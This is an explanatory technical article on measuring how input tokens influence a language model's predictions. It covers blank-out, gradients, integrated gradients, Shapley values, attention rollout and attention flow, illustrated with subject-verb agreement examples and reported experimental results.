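# Attention flow, value zeroing and related methods for measuring how tokens influence a language model

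## Token influence and how it can be defined

Attribution methods give each input token an attribution score, which estimates how much that token contributed to a particular prediction by a language model. For example, suppose a model is given "The keys to the cabinet" and predicts "are". In English, the verb agrees with "keys", the head of its subject. But the model could have relied instead on "cabinet", which is right next to the verb, or on neither noun. Measuring contribution is difficult mainly because "contributed" has several reasonable definitions that give different answers.

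The example comes from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), which builds a test around it. In this number prediction task, a network receives a sentence up to a present-tense verb and must predict whether the verb is singular or plural. The test uses about 1.35 million such problems drawn from Wikipedia. The hard ones contain an agreement attractor, a noun like "cabinet" that comes between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject. The paper's network was an LSTM, a recurrent design that processes one word at a time and that transformers have since largely replaced. Its error rate was 0.83% overall, roughly 6% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, and 17.6% with four attractors.

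Those error rates are now out of date. The task is still used because it comes with a clear expectation about which word should matter, and *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) used it for that reason.

### From tokens to a prediction

Language models operate on tokens, which can be whole words or, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, smaller word pieces. Here each word counts as one token. The model looks up each token in a learned table to get its embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred or several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then rewrites these vectors step by step.

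Each layer of a transformer has two parts, and attention comes first. The layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a matching score. A softmax (exponentiate the scores, then divide by their sum) turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. For all positions at once, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote this as

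Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows. The division by √dₖ, the square root of the key's length, keeps the scores from growing so large that the softmax saturates.

Suppose that at the last position the scaled scores for "keys", "cabinet" and "the" are 2, 1 and 0, and we ignore the other words. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is 0.67 times the value vector of "keys", plus 0.24 times that of "cabinet", plus 0.09 times that of "the". Each word's contribution therefore depends on its value vector as well as its weight. If the value vector of "keys" were tiny, it would add little to the output despite its large weight, which is one reason researchers dispute whether attention weights explain anything.

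A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight, with vectors of length 64 inside each head and 512 outside. The layer combines the heads' outputs and adds the result to the vector that came in. This addition is the residual connection. The second part of the layer is a feed-forward network, two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them, and it too adds its output to its input. Leaving out normalisation, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the layer like this:

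x_mid = x + Attention(X)

x_out = x_mid + FFN(x_mid)

Here x is one token's vector, and X contains the vectors at every position that token can attend to. Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. The original design applied it after each addition, but current models apply it before each part.

The feed-forward network and normalisation work on each position separately, so only attention carries information from one token to another. But the feed-forward network can amplify or cancel what attention brought in, and the residual connection keeps the token's old vector in the sum. The attention weights alone therefore do not determine how much one token affected another. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary item, called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

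In an encoder, every position can attend to every other, whether earlier or later. A decoder, such as a GPT-style model, blocks attention to later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. A decoder predicts "are" from the final vector at the position of "cabinet", so anything "keys" contributed must have reached that position through attention in some layer. Many of the early experiments on token influence used encoders. For example, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small encoder with six layers and eight heads. They added an extra token whose final vector fed a singular-or-plural classifier, and the model reached 96% accuracy on the agreement task.

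### Removing a token

The most direct way to measure a token's influence is to take it away. Blank-out, as Abnar and Zuidema use it, replaces each token in turn with the symbol for an unknown word and measures the change in the probability of the correct answer:

blank-out score of token i = p(answer | full input) − p(answer | input with token i blanked)

Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.90 on the full input, 0.50 with "keys" blanked and 0.93 with "cabinet" blanked. Then "keys" scores 0.40 and "cabinet", the attractor, scores −0.03 because its presence slightly lowered the probability of "are".

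This measurement involves at least three decisions. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert and Lundberg, 2020) sorts a class of explanation methods by them: how the method removes a feature, which output it tracks, and how it summarises the effect. The output could be a probability, a logit, or the log-probability of an entire response. The first decision causes the most trouble because a neural network has no built-in way to represent a missing token, so a substitute, called the baseline, has to take its place.

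A token's score depends on the baseline that replaces it. If "key" replaces "keys" in the example instead of the neutral symbol, the probability of "are" might fall to 0.05, and the score for "keys" might rise from 0.40 to 0.85. Both scores are valid, because the neutral symbol allows a comparison with a sentence whose subject has no visible number, and "key" allows a comparison with one whose subject is singular.

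The model may also never have seen a fixed neutral baseline, such as a padding symbol or an embedding of all zeros, and may behave erratically on it, as Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) warn in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*. One alternative is to fill the gap with sampled words and average the results, but there is disagreement over whether the samples should fit the rest of the sentence. Suppose the input had been "These keys to the cabinet". Fillers that fit would nearly all be plural nouns, so the model would still predict "are", and "keys" would score close to zero even if the model had relied on it heavily. Fillers drawn without regard to context avoid this problem but produce unnatural sentences.

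Which baseline to use for current models is still an open question. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) rejects zero and average-value baselines and uses a mask symbol instead, on the grounds that this removes a word's meaning without producing unfamiliar input. That is plausible if the model was trained with such a symbol, but doubtful otherwise. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, use the end-of-sequence token, which models see in training, but rarely in the middle of a phrase. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at Guide Labs, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, changed the model instead. Their Steerling-8B learns by restoring masked tokens, so it sees positions with no information throughout training. This is probably the cleanest solution to the baseline problem, but it does not help explain a model that already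 exists.

### Gradients

Blank-out needs a separate run of the model for every token. A gradient needs one forward and one backward pass for all of them. It measures how fast the output would change if the input changed very slightly. Write f for the model's output (the logit or probability of the predicted token), xᵢ for the embedding of token i, and x′ for a baseline input. Three definitions are in common use:

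- Gradient: the length of the vector ∂f/∂xᵢ. It measures sensitivity and has no sign.
- Gradient times input: the dot product xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. It turns sensitivity into an estimate of contribution, and it can be negative.
- Integrated gradients: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα. It accumulates the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They motivated the method with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, and x is the only possible cause. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0. Integrated gradients uses the whole path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half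 of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

Integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over steps along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough, and they recommend checking that the attributions add up to roughly the actual difference in output. The method still needs a baseline. For text they chose the all-zero embedding, though they conceded that it corresponds to no valid input. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector roughly represents an unimportant word.

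DeltaTrace keeps the single backward pass but replaces the slope at a point with the slope between two points. It runs the model on the original and masked inputs, and at each operation it divides the change in output by the change in input. In the flat-function example, that slope is (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0.5, and multiplying it by the displacement of 2 again gives 1. The token scores then add up to the measured change in the response's log-probability. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that two earlier methods that propagate such finite slopes can assign different scores to two networks that compute the same function. This problem probably affects DeltaTrace too, because it also has to adopt rules for dividing a change among several inputs that changed together.

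### The Shapley value and two small games

How to divide a joint effect is a problem that game theory met first. The Shapley value distributes the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players; here the players are tokens. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the tokens in the set S are present and baselines fill the other positions. With n tokens, the value for token i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

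where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an equivalent description that is easier to hold in mind: add the tokens one at a time in random order, note how much the output changes when token i arrives, and average over all orders.

Two games with two tokens, A and B, show how this differs from blank-out. In the first, the output is 1 only if both tokens are present, much as "not bad" needs both words to count as praise. In the second, the output is 1 if either token is present, much as either word in "these keys" is enough to mark the plural.

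| Tokens present | Output if both are needed | Output if either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

In the game where tokens A and B are both needed, the output is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Blanking either token lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1, and the scores add up to 2 although the output to be explained is only 1. The Shapley value averages each token's contribution over the two orders in which the tokens can be added. The first token adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each token averages 0.5.

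In the other game, either token alone is enough to produce an output of 1. Blanking A leaves the output at 1 because B is still present, so A scores 0, and B scores 0 for the same reason. Blank-out therefore assigns no influence to any of the input. The Shapley value again gives each token 0.5, because the first token added raises the output by 1, the second adds nothing, and each token comes first in half of the orderings.

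Gradient methods differ in the same way. The product AB is a smooth version of the first game, and A + B − AB is a smooth version of the second. With both inputs at 1, gradient times input gives each input 1 for the product and 0 for A + B − AB, as blank-out does. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give each input 0.5 in both games, as the Shapley value does. However, integrated gradients and the Shapley value do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole change to the first number, while the Shapley value divides it equally. They call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

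Redundancy of the second kind is common in language. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the failure it causes when the players are cooperating AI agents rather than tokens. In one case, the reference attribution gave three agents scores of 3, 11 and 0, while leaving out one agent at a time gave 0, 8 and 0. When every agent has a clone that can take its place, the leave-one-out scores collapse completely.

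The Shapley value gives sensible scores for both games, but it has two drawbacks. First, the scores are 0.5 and 0.5 in both games, even though the games work in opposite ways, so nobody could tell from the scores which game describes the model. Telling them apart requires a measure of interaction, meaning an effect that tokens have together beyond the sum of their separate effects. Second, the exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of tokens. That takes 32 runs for "The keys to the cabinet" and is far beyond any computer for a prompt of a thousand tokens, so practical versions use samples or approximations.

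The Shapley value also has the baseline problem. Theorists often recommend it because it is the only way of dividing credit that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that it is no longer unique once one has to define an absent feature. In one of their examples, the model computes y² and ignores x, and in the data x = 5 occurs only together with y = 5. If "absent" means averaging over the cases that match the features still present, then at x = 5, y = 5 the ignored feature x receives half of the credit, whereas with a fixed baseline it receives none. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes the more general point that every such method builds in assumptions, and that its scores can be interpreted only relative to those assumptions.

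### Mixing inside a layer and attribution to the output

The definitions so far connect an input token to the final output, but much of the work on transformers measures a more local kind of influence. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) uses "context mixing" for the process by which a token's vector takes in information from the tokens around it, layer by layer. A context-mixing score describes how much token j contributed to the new vector of token i in one layer. A sentence of n tokens therefore has an n × n table of scores for each layer, or twelve tables in the standard BERT encoder, whereas attribution produces a single row of n numbers for one prediction.

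A token can score high on mixing and low on attribution. For example, the vector at the last position may take in a lot of information from "cabinet", about furniture or about what tends to be locked, without any of it affecting the choice between "are" and "is". Getting attribution from mixing scores requires chaining the scores across layers, which introduces further assumptions.

Removing a token also has different consequences in the two settings. Blanking a word at a layer's input changes its query and key as well as its value, so the attention weights shift for the whole sentence. This shift is a legitimate part of the token's effect on the output, but it distorts a measurement of how the layer mixed the original sentence.

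### Faithfulness and plausibility

If a method gives "keys" the highest score, its agreement with grammar should not count in its favour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain why in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

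They argue that human approval cannot test whether an explanation is faithful, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They also argue that usefulness cannot test faithfulness, and imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation.

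In the agreement task, it is easy to confuse the word that should matter according to English grammar with the word the model actually used. When Linzen and colleagues gave a network only the nouns of each sentence, in order, it still got the verb's number right about 95% of the time. A correct "are" is therefore weak evidence that a model identified the subject. If a model wrongly produces "is", a faithful method may well have to give its highest score to "cabinet", which an evaluation based on grammar would mark as an error.

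Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that every heat map of token scores assumes the parts of the input contribute independently of one another. The assumption fails in both of the small games. They don't dismiss such maps as worthless, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will be wrong on some inputs, so every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They want researchers to establish how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and kinds of input. Most tests of faithfulness delete the highest-scoring tokens and measure how much the output changes, so the results again depend on the choice of baseline.

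### The research groups

Three Dutch groups did much of the work on these questions for language models. Abnar, Zuidema and Jumelet worked at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC). At Tilburg University, the research is part of cognitive science and artificial intelligence, which is Afra Alishahi's field. According to the ILLC, she helped organise the first workshop devoted to analysing neural networks for language, held in 2018. Arianna Bisazza and Gabriele Sarti belonged to the Center for Language and Cognition (CLCG) in Groningen.

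The InDeep consortium, led by Zuidema, links the three with other universities and companies. The Dutch research council NWO funds it. The grant is 2 million euros according to the project description, InterpretingDL's *InDeep*, but 1.9 million according to the University of Groningen's *NWA-ORC awards 1.9 million euros to dr. Arianna Bisazza and consortium* (2020). The project was planned to run from mid-2021 to mid-2026, though the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam lists an end date of August 2027. Sarti's doctorate, in December 2025, was InDeep's first. Attention rollout and attention flow predate the consortium and were supported by an earlier NWO grant. Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced contextual decomposition in the United States in 2018. It splits a network's internal state into the part due to a chosen phrase and the rest. The Amsterdam group later generalised it.

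## Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention weights are tempting to use as attribution scores. The model already computes them, and they look like shares of credit because they are never negative and each position's weights add up to 1. Attention rollout and attention flow convert these weights into scores for input tokens. Abnar and Zuidema proposed both methods in 2020, when researchers were debating whether attention weights can explain a model's behavior.

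### The dispute over attention weights

The argument over whether attention weights explain predictions began with pre-transformer models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks in which an LSTM reads the text in both directions and a single attention layer averages its states. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

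Neither expectation held up well. Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged about 0.4 between attention weights and gradients on sentences from film reviews, and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. Attention weights agreed about as weakly with leave-one-out scores, although gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed noticeably better with each other. For one negative review, they also found different attention weights that moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" while the model's output stayed at 0.01.

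Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and detached them from the part of the network that normally computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would attend this way. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, and many different sets of weights can give the same weighted average of 179 numbers. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought attention could provide an explanation, even if not the only one.

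They proposed several tests of their own. Forcing the weights to be uniform barely lowered the model's F1 score on one news dataset (from 0.964 to 0.960), so attention contributed little there and the dataset could not settle the question. In another test, they passed the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes, this network scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with uniform ones. It scored 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend to other words, though on a similar task about anaemia such weights did as well as the originals. The weights evidently contain information about which words are useful for a task, but this doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words.

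Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, edited the attention weights of trained classifiers and found that attention "noisily predicts" importance, but that gradients often predict better which weights matter. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, then asked why anyone would use attention to find which input words mattered for a prediction, when gradient and erasure methods address that goal directly and cover the whole computation from embedding to output. They found it odd that researchers check attention against gradients when they could use the gradients instead. Their objection also applies to rollout and flow, since Abnar and Zuidema checked both against gradients.

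An LSTM's state at "waste" already contains information from the neighbouring words, so a weight on that state is partly a weight on those neighbours. One of Jain and Wallace's results suggests that this mixing causes the problem. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film-review sentences rose from about 0.4 to 0.69.

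Transformers repeat this mixing in every layer. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) used a gradient-based measure to confirm that self-attention strongly mixes a token's information with information from its context, mostly from nearby words. A learned linear map could still recover which token had started at a given position, so the mixing does not erase the token's identity. Even so, a model that attends to the position of "keys" in its sixth layer is attending to a mixture of information from several words. Rollout and flow are meant to trace that mixture back to the input.

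### Rollout as a product of matrices

Let V_l hold the token vectors entering layer l, one per row, and let W be the layer's attention matrix, averaged over heads. Row i of W contains the weights that position i gives to every position. Abnar and Zuidema approximate the attention part of the layer, including its residual connection, as

V_{l+1} = V_l + W V_l = (W + I) V_l

where I is the identity matrix. This leaves out the value matrices and the feed-forward network. Each row of W adds up to 1, so each row of W + I adds up to 2, and dividing by 2 gives

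A = 0.5W + 0.5I

The residual connection therefore receives half of the weight purely because of the normalisation. The derivation does not measure how much the residual contributes in a real model.

Rollout treats each entry of A as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. Along a path through several layers, the proportions multiply. Several paths can connect the same input token to the same top position, so rollout adds up their products. Matrix multiplication does exactly this:

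Rollout = A_L A_{L−1} ... A_1

The row for the position of interest contains one score per input token, and the scores add up to 1. Abnar and Zuidema give the running time as O(d·n²) for d layers and n tokens, which is the time needed to carry a single row down through the layers. Computing the full n × n table with ordinary matrix multiplication takes about n times as long.

### Flow as a problem about capacities

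Attention flow uses the same graph and numbers but treats each number as a capacity, the most that its edge can carry. Whatever enters an intermediate node must also leave it. A token's score is the largest amount that can travel between the top position and that token under these two constraints. A single path can carry only as much as the edge with the smallest capacity allows. Paths that share an edge must also share its capacity, so their amounts can't simply be added, and computing the score requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

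Attention flow calculates each token's score separately, with the whole network available each time, so the scores need not add up to 1. Its stated running time is O(d²·n⁴), so doubling the length of the text multiplies the time by 16, compared with 4 for rollout. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) reports that flow took between 1.4 and 2.1 seconds per predicted word for a seven-word prompt to GPT-2. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) left flow out of its experiments because it was too slow.

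### A case where the two methods disagree

Take a model with two tokens and two layers. After the adjustment for the residual connection, the first layer has

A = [[0.7, 0.3], [0, 1]]

and the top node, at position 1 in the second layer, has the row [0.7, 0.3]. Three paths with nonzero weight lead from the top node to the input.

| Path from the top node | Weights | Product | Narrowest edge |
|---|---|---|---|
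| Through position 1 to token 1 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| Through position 1 to token 2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| Through position 2 to token 2 | 0.3, 1 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

Rollout gives token 1 a score of 0.49 and token 2 a score of 0.21 + 0.30 = 0.51. Flow gives token 1 a score of 0.7 and token 2 a score of 0.6, because the two paths to token 2 share no edge and their capacities add up. The two methods therefore rank the tokens in opposite orders.

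The difference comes from how each method treats a chain of fairly strong edges. Rollout multiplies the weights along a path, so the path 0.7, 0.7 contributes 0.49. Flow limits a path only by its smallest weight, so the same path carries 0.7, which is 0.21 more than its rollout score. Token 2 gains only 0.09 because one of its paths includes an edge of weight 1, which doesn't reduce the path's value under either method. The gap widens with depth. A chain of six edges of 0.7 contributes 0.12 to rollout but still carries 0.7 under flow.

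If layers worked as the simplified equation describes, rollout would be right, and the top vector would be proportional to 0.49 times the first embedding plus 0.51 times the second. Flow measures the most that could get through, which doesn't correspond to any such calculation. Abnar and Zuidema defend flow on empirical grounds. Because the equation is only a rough approximation, they think rollout's strictness doesn't make it more accurate, and the looser method may be less affected by the errors.

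### Agreement with blank-out and gradients

They tested both methods on the encoder they had trained for subject-verb agreement. For 2,000 test sentences, they ranked the input tokens by the attention from the extra classification token. They compared this ranking with the blank-out scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
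|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the top layer, where the classifier gets its input, rollout and flow correlate with blank-out scores much more strongly than raw attention does. The correlations with gradients at that layer are 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. These top-layer correlations vary a lot from sentence to sentence, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.39.

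In the first row of the table, however, raw attention in layer 1 reaches 0.69, almost as high as anything rollout or flow achieves. This fits the idea that mixing is the problem, since every position in layer 1 still holds a single token. But it also means that someone explaining this model could have used the first layer's weights alone and done about as well. Rollout and flow start at only 0.32 because of the residual term, which adds 0.5 to the classification token's link to itself in layer 1. The term leaves the order of all the other tokens unchanged, so the whole drop presumably comes from that one entry.

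In one sentence that the model got wrong, both methods gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the subject. Making that noun singular flipped the model's answer, so the scores had apparently identified a word that influenced the answer.

The strong result comes from one small model trained on one narrow task, and the results were much weaker on a pretrained model. For DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the top-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. All three are therefore very poor substitutes for the gradient on this task. Abnar and Zuidema used only 100 sentences, and the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so chance could account for the differences between the methods.

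In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) measured attention flow from the decoder back to the source words to find out why translation models sometimes drop a "not". They found no deficiency in the flow that would help detect or repair the error, and concluded that it was not simply caused by a lack of transferred information. That may be right, but flow measures how much information could get through, so a normal score is also compatible with a model that received the negation and then cancelled it or did not use it.

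### How well the assumptions hold

The equal weight for the residual connection is open to criticism, and changing it can alter the ranking in the two-token example. If the residual counted for 0.6 instead of 0.5, rollout would give 0.58 and 0.42, and token 1 would come first. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) tests the assumption on pretrained decoders, across 30 combinations of model and dataset. It compares rollout's distribution of influence over positions with the measured influence, using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much influence one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. In these models, a fixed residual weight barely reduced the distance, from 0.62 with no residual to 0.60. Letting the weight vary from layer to layer, which estimates the residual's contribution better, reduced it to 0.09. These results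 concern the broad pattern over positions, and a method could get that pattern right and still misrank the words in a particular sentence.

Averaging attention across heads can hide the head that matters. Metzger and colleagues gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "John is a good killer", which it labelled negative with a probability of 0.89. Adding a smiling emoji changed the label to positive, but averaged attention flow still ranked "killer" as the most important word. When they computed flow separately for each head, they found heads whose flow went entirely to the emoji. This approach is also imperfect, because each layer combines its heads' outputs before passing them to the next, so a path that stays within "head 3" through every layer doesn't correspond to a separate channel in the model.

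Both methods also ignore the value vectors, which matters most for attention sinks. A sink is a position, usually the first, that attracts a lot of attention whatever token is there. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) gives the usual explanation that the weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must put its weight somewhere, and the first token is always visible. Earlier work that it reviews found that sink tokens have small value vectors, so the attention they receive has little effect. Rollout and flow still count this attention in full. Later scores address the problem by including the value vectors.

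Neither method's scores depend on which answer is being explained. When a model chooses between "are" and "is", rollout produces the same scores for both because the attention weights are the same. As Chefer and colleagues point out, rollout also cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Blank-out could assign "cabinet" a score of −0.03 in the earlier example, but rollout and flow scores are never negative, so a distracting noun and a helpful one can get similar scores.

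Decoders add a bias toward early tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this, since all their experiments used encoders, and recommended normalising for how many positions each token can see. Suppose there are two tokens, and in every layer the second position gives half of its attention to each. The first position can see only itself. With the fixed residual,

A = [[1, 0], [0.25, 0.75]]

and after twelve layers the second token's share of its own final vector is 0.75¹², or about 3%. Rollout therefore credits the first token with 97%, even though the model attended to both equally throughout. Without the residual the second token's share would be 0.02%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved the general result for attention without residual connections: under a decoder's mask and mild conditions on the weights, the product of the attention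 matrices converges to the first token as depth grows.

Wu and colleagues think this reflects a real bias in language models, and part of it probably does. Models often handle material at the start of a prompt better than material in the middle. But the influence measured in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* is often U-shaped, with the latest tokens mattering as well as the earliest, and rollout with a fixed residual matched it poorly. Some of rollout's bias toward early tokens must therefore come from the method.

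Metzger and colleagues extended attention flow to decoders with a normalisation of the kind Abnar and Zuidema had asked for, under which every token would receive the same flow if all attention weights were equal. The first token still dominated in GPT-2 and in DialoGPT, a conversational model, regardless of the input. They suggested that DialoGPT may have learned this from Reddit, where many comments are very short. An attention sink is a more likely cause, because GPT-2 behaves the same way and was not trained on Reddit conversations. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward network's handling of the position signal, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. Normalising for the number of visible positions cannot correct for these causes.

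### What the Shapley theorem covers

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that attention flow yields Shapley values, which seemed to give the method a theoretical foundation. They also proved that raw attention weights, rollout and leave-one-out scores are not Shapley values of any game, except in degenerate cases, and therefore recommended flow to practitioners.

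In the theorem's game, the players are the nodes of a single layer, for example the input tokens. One runs a maximum-flow algorithm once, on the whole attention graph, and keeps the result fixed. The payoff of a set of tokens is the part of this flow that passes through them. Adding a token to any set therefore raises the payoff by the flow through that token. Because this increase is the same whatever order the tokens are added in, it is the token's Shapley value.

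The payoff is therefore an amount of attention flow, not the probability of "are", and the theorem does not show how that probability would change if a token were missing. The fairness conditions also apply to flow, so a token that "adds nothing", and therefore scores zero, is one that no flow passes through. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that the payoff does not reflect whether the prediction is correct, but they suggest that if a token has flow in one layer and none in the next, the model has finished extracting the token's information about the label. The theorem does not support this suggestion, because attention flow does not measure information about the label.

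The proof also has a gap. Metzger and colleagues objected that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the graph, so one token's contribution may depend on whether the other is present. This happens in the two-token example, where token 1 alone can receive 0.7 and token 2 alone can receive 0.6, but the top node's edges have a total capacity of 1.0. Recalculating the maximum flow for each set of tokens gives payoffs of 0.7 for token 1, 0.6 for token 2 and 1.0 for both. The Shapley values are then 0.55 and 0.45, which differ from the attention flow scores of 0.7 and 0.6.

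Fixing a single flow in advance avoids the competition, but the maximum flow is often not unique. The total of 1.0 can divide between the two tokens anywhere from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6, and the split depends on the algorithm used. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) showed in *Generalized Attention Flow* that such ties are common in practice and concluded that the scores in the original theorem are not well defined.

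There are two ways to repair the theorem. Metzger and colleagues calculate a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did, and define the payoff of a set as the sum of these flows. The scores are then Shapley values by construction, and Metzger and colleagues call this result trivial. In the example, the payoff for both tokens together would be 1.3, more than the graph can carry. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht keep the single flow but add a logarithmic penalty that grows without limit as the flow on any edge approaches zero or the edge's capacity. The penalised problem has exactly one solution, so the theorem holds for it. Both versions still divide attention flow among the tokens, which leaves open whether the scores are faithful to the model's prediction.

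### Successors that use gradients

Chefer and colleagues kept rollout's product over layers and changed what goes into it. In place of A they use

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

Here ∇A is the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to the attention weights, and R is a relevance score. To compute R, the method starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and distributes it backwards through every layer, keeping the total constant. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign means negative values become zero. The gradient makes the result depend on the chosen class and gives different heads different weights, while the relevance scores include the effects of the parts of the network that attention weights leave out.

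They tested this mainly on a vision transformer, whose tokens are patches of an image. If the scores are faithful, deleting the highest-scoring pixels first should make the model's accuracy fall quickly. Averaged over deletions of 10% to 90% of the pixels, accuracy was 24.0% with raw attention, 20.1% with rollout and 17.0% with the new method. The new scores also matched the outlines of objects better, with a pixel accuracy of 79.7% against 73.5% for rollout. However, this measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since a model may recognise a dog by its ears alone.

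In an ablation in the same paper, Chefer and colleagues dropped the product over layers and used only the layer nearest the output. Accuracy under deletion, where lower is better, rose only from 17.0% to 18.0%, still below rollout's 20.1%. Most of the improvement over rollout therefore came from the gradients and relevance scores, and chaining the layers added a little. Chaining does not require attention weights, and later work applied it to value-zeroing scores.

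Azarkhalili and Libbrecht made a similar change to flow. They set the capacities to the attention weights, to the positive part of each weight's gradient, or to the positive part of the weight multiplied by its gradient. To test the resulting scores, they mask the top-scored 10% to 90% of tokens in texts given to sentiment and topic classifiers and measure the average drop in the probability of the predicted label, where a larger drop is better.

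| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow, attention only | Flow, attention × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.427 | 0.401 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.498 | 0.350 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.429 | 0.409 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.439 | 0.434 |
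| AG News (news topics) | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.398 | 0.393 |

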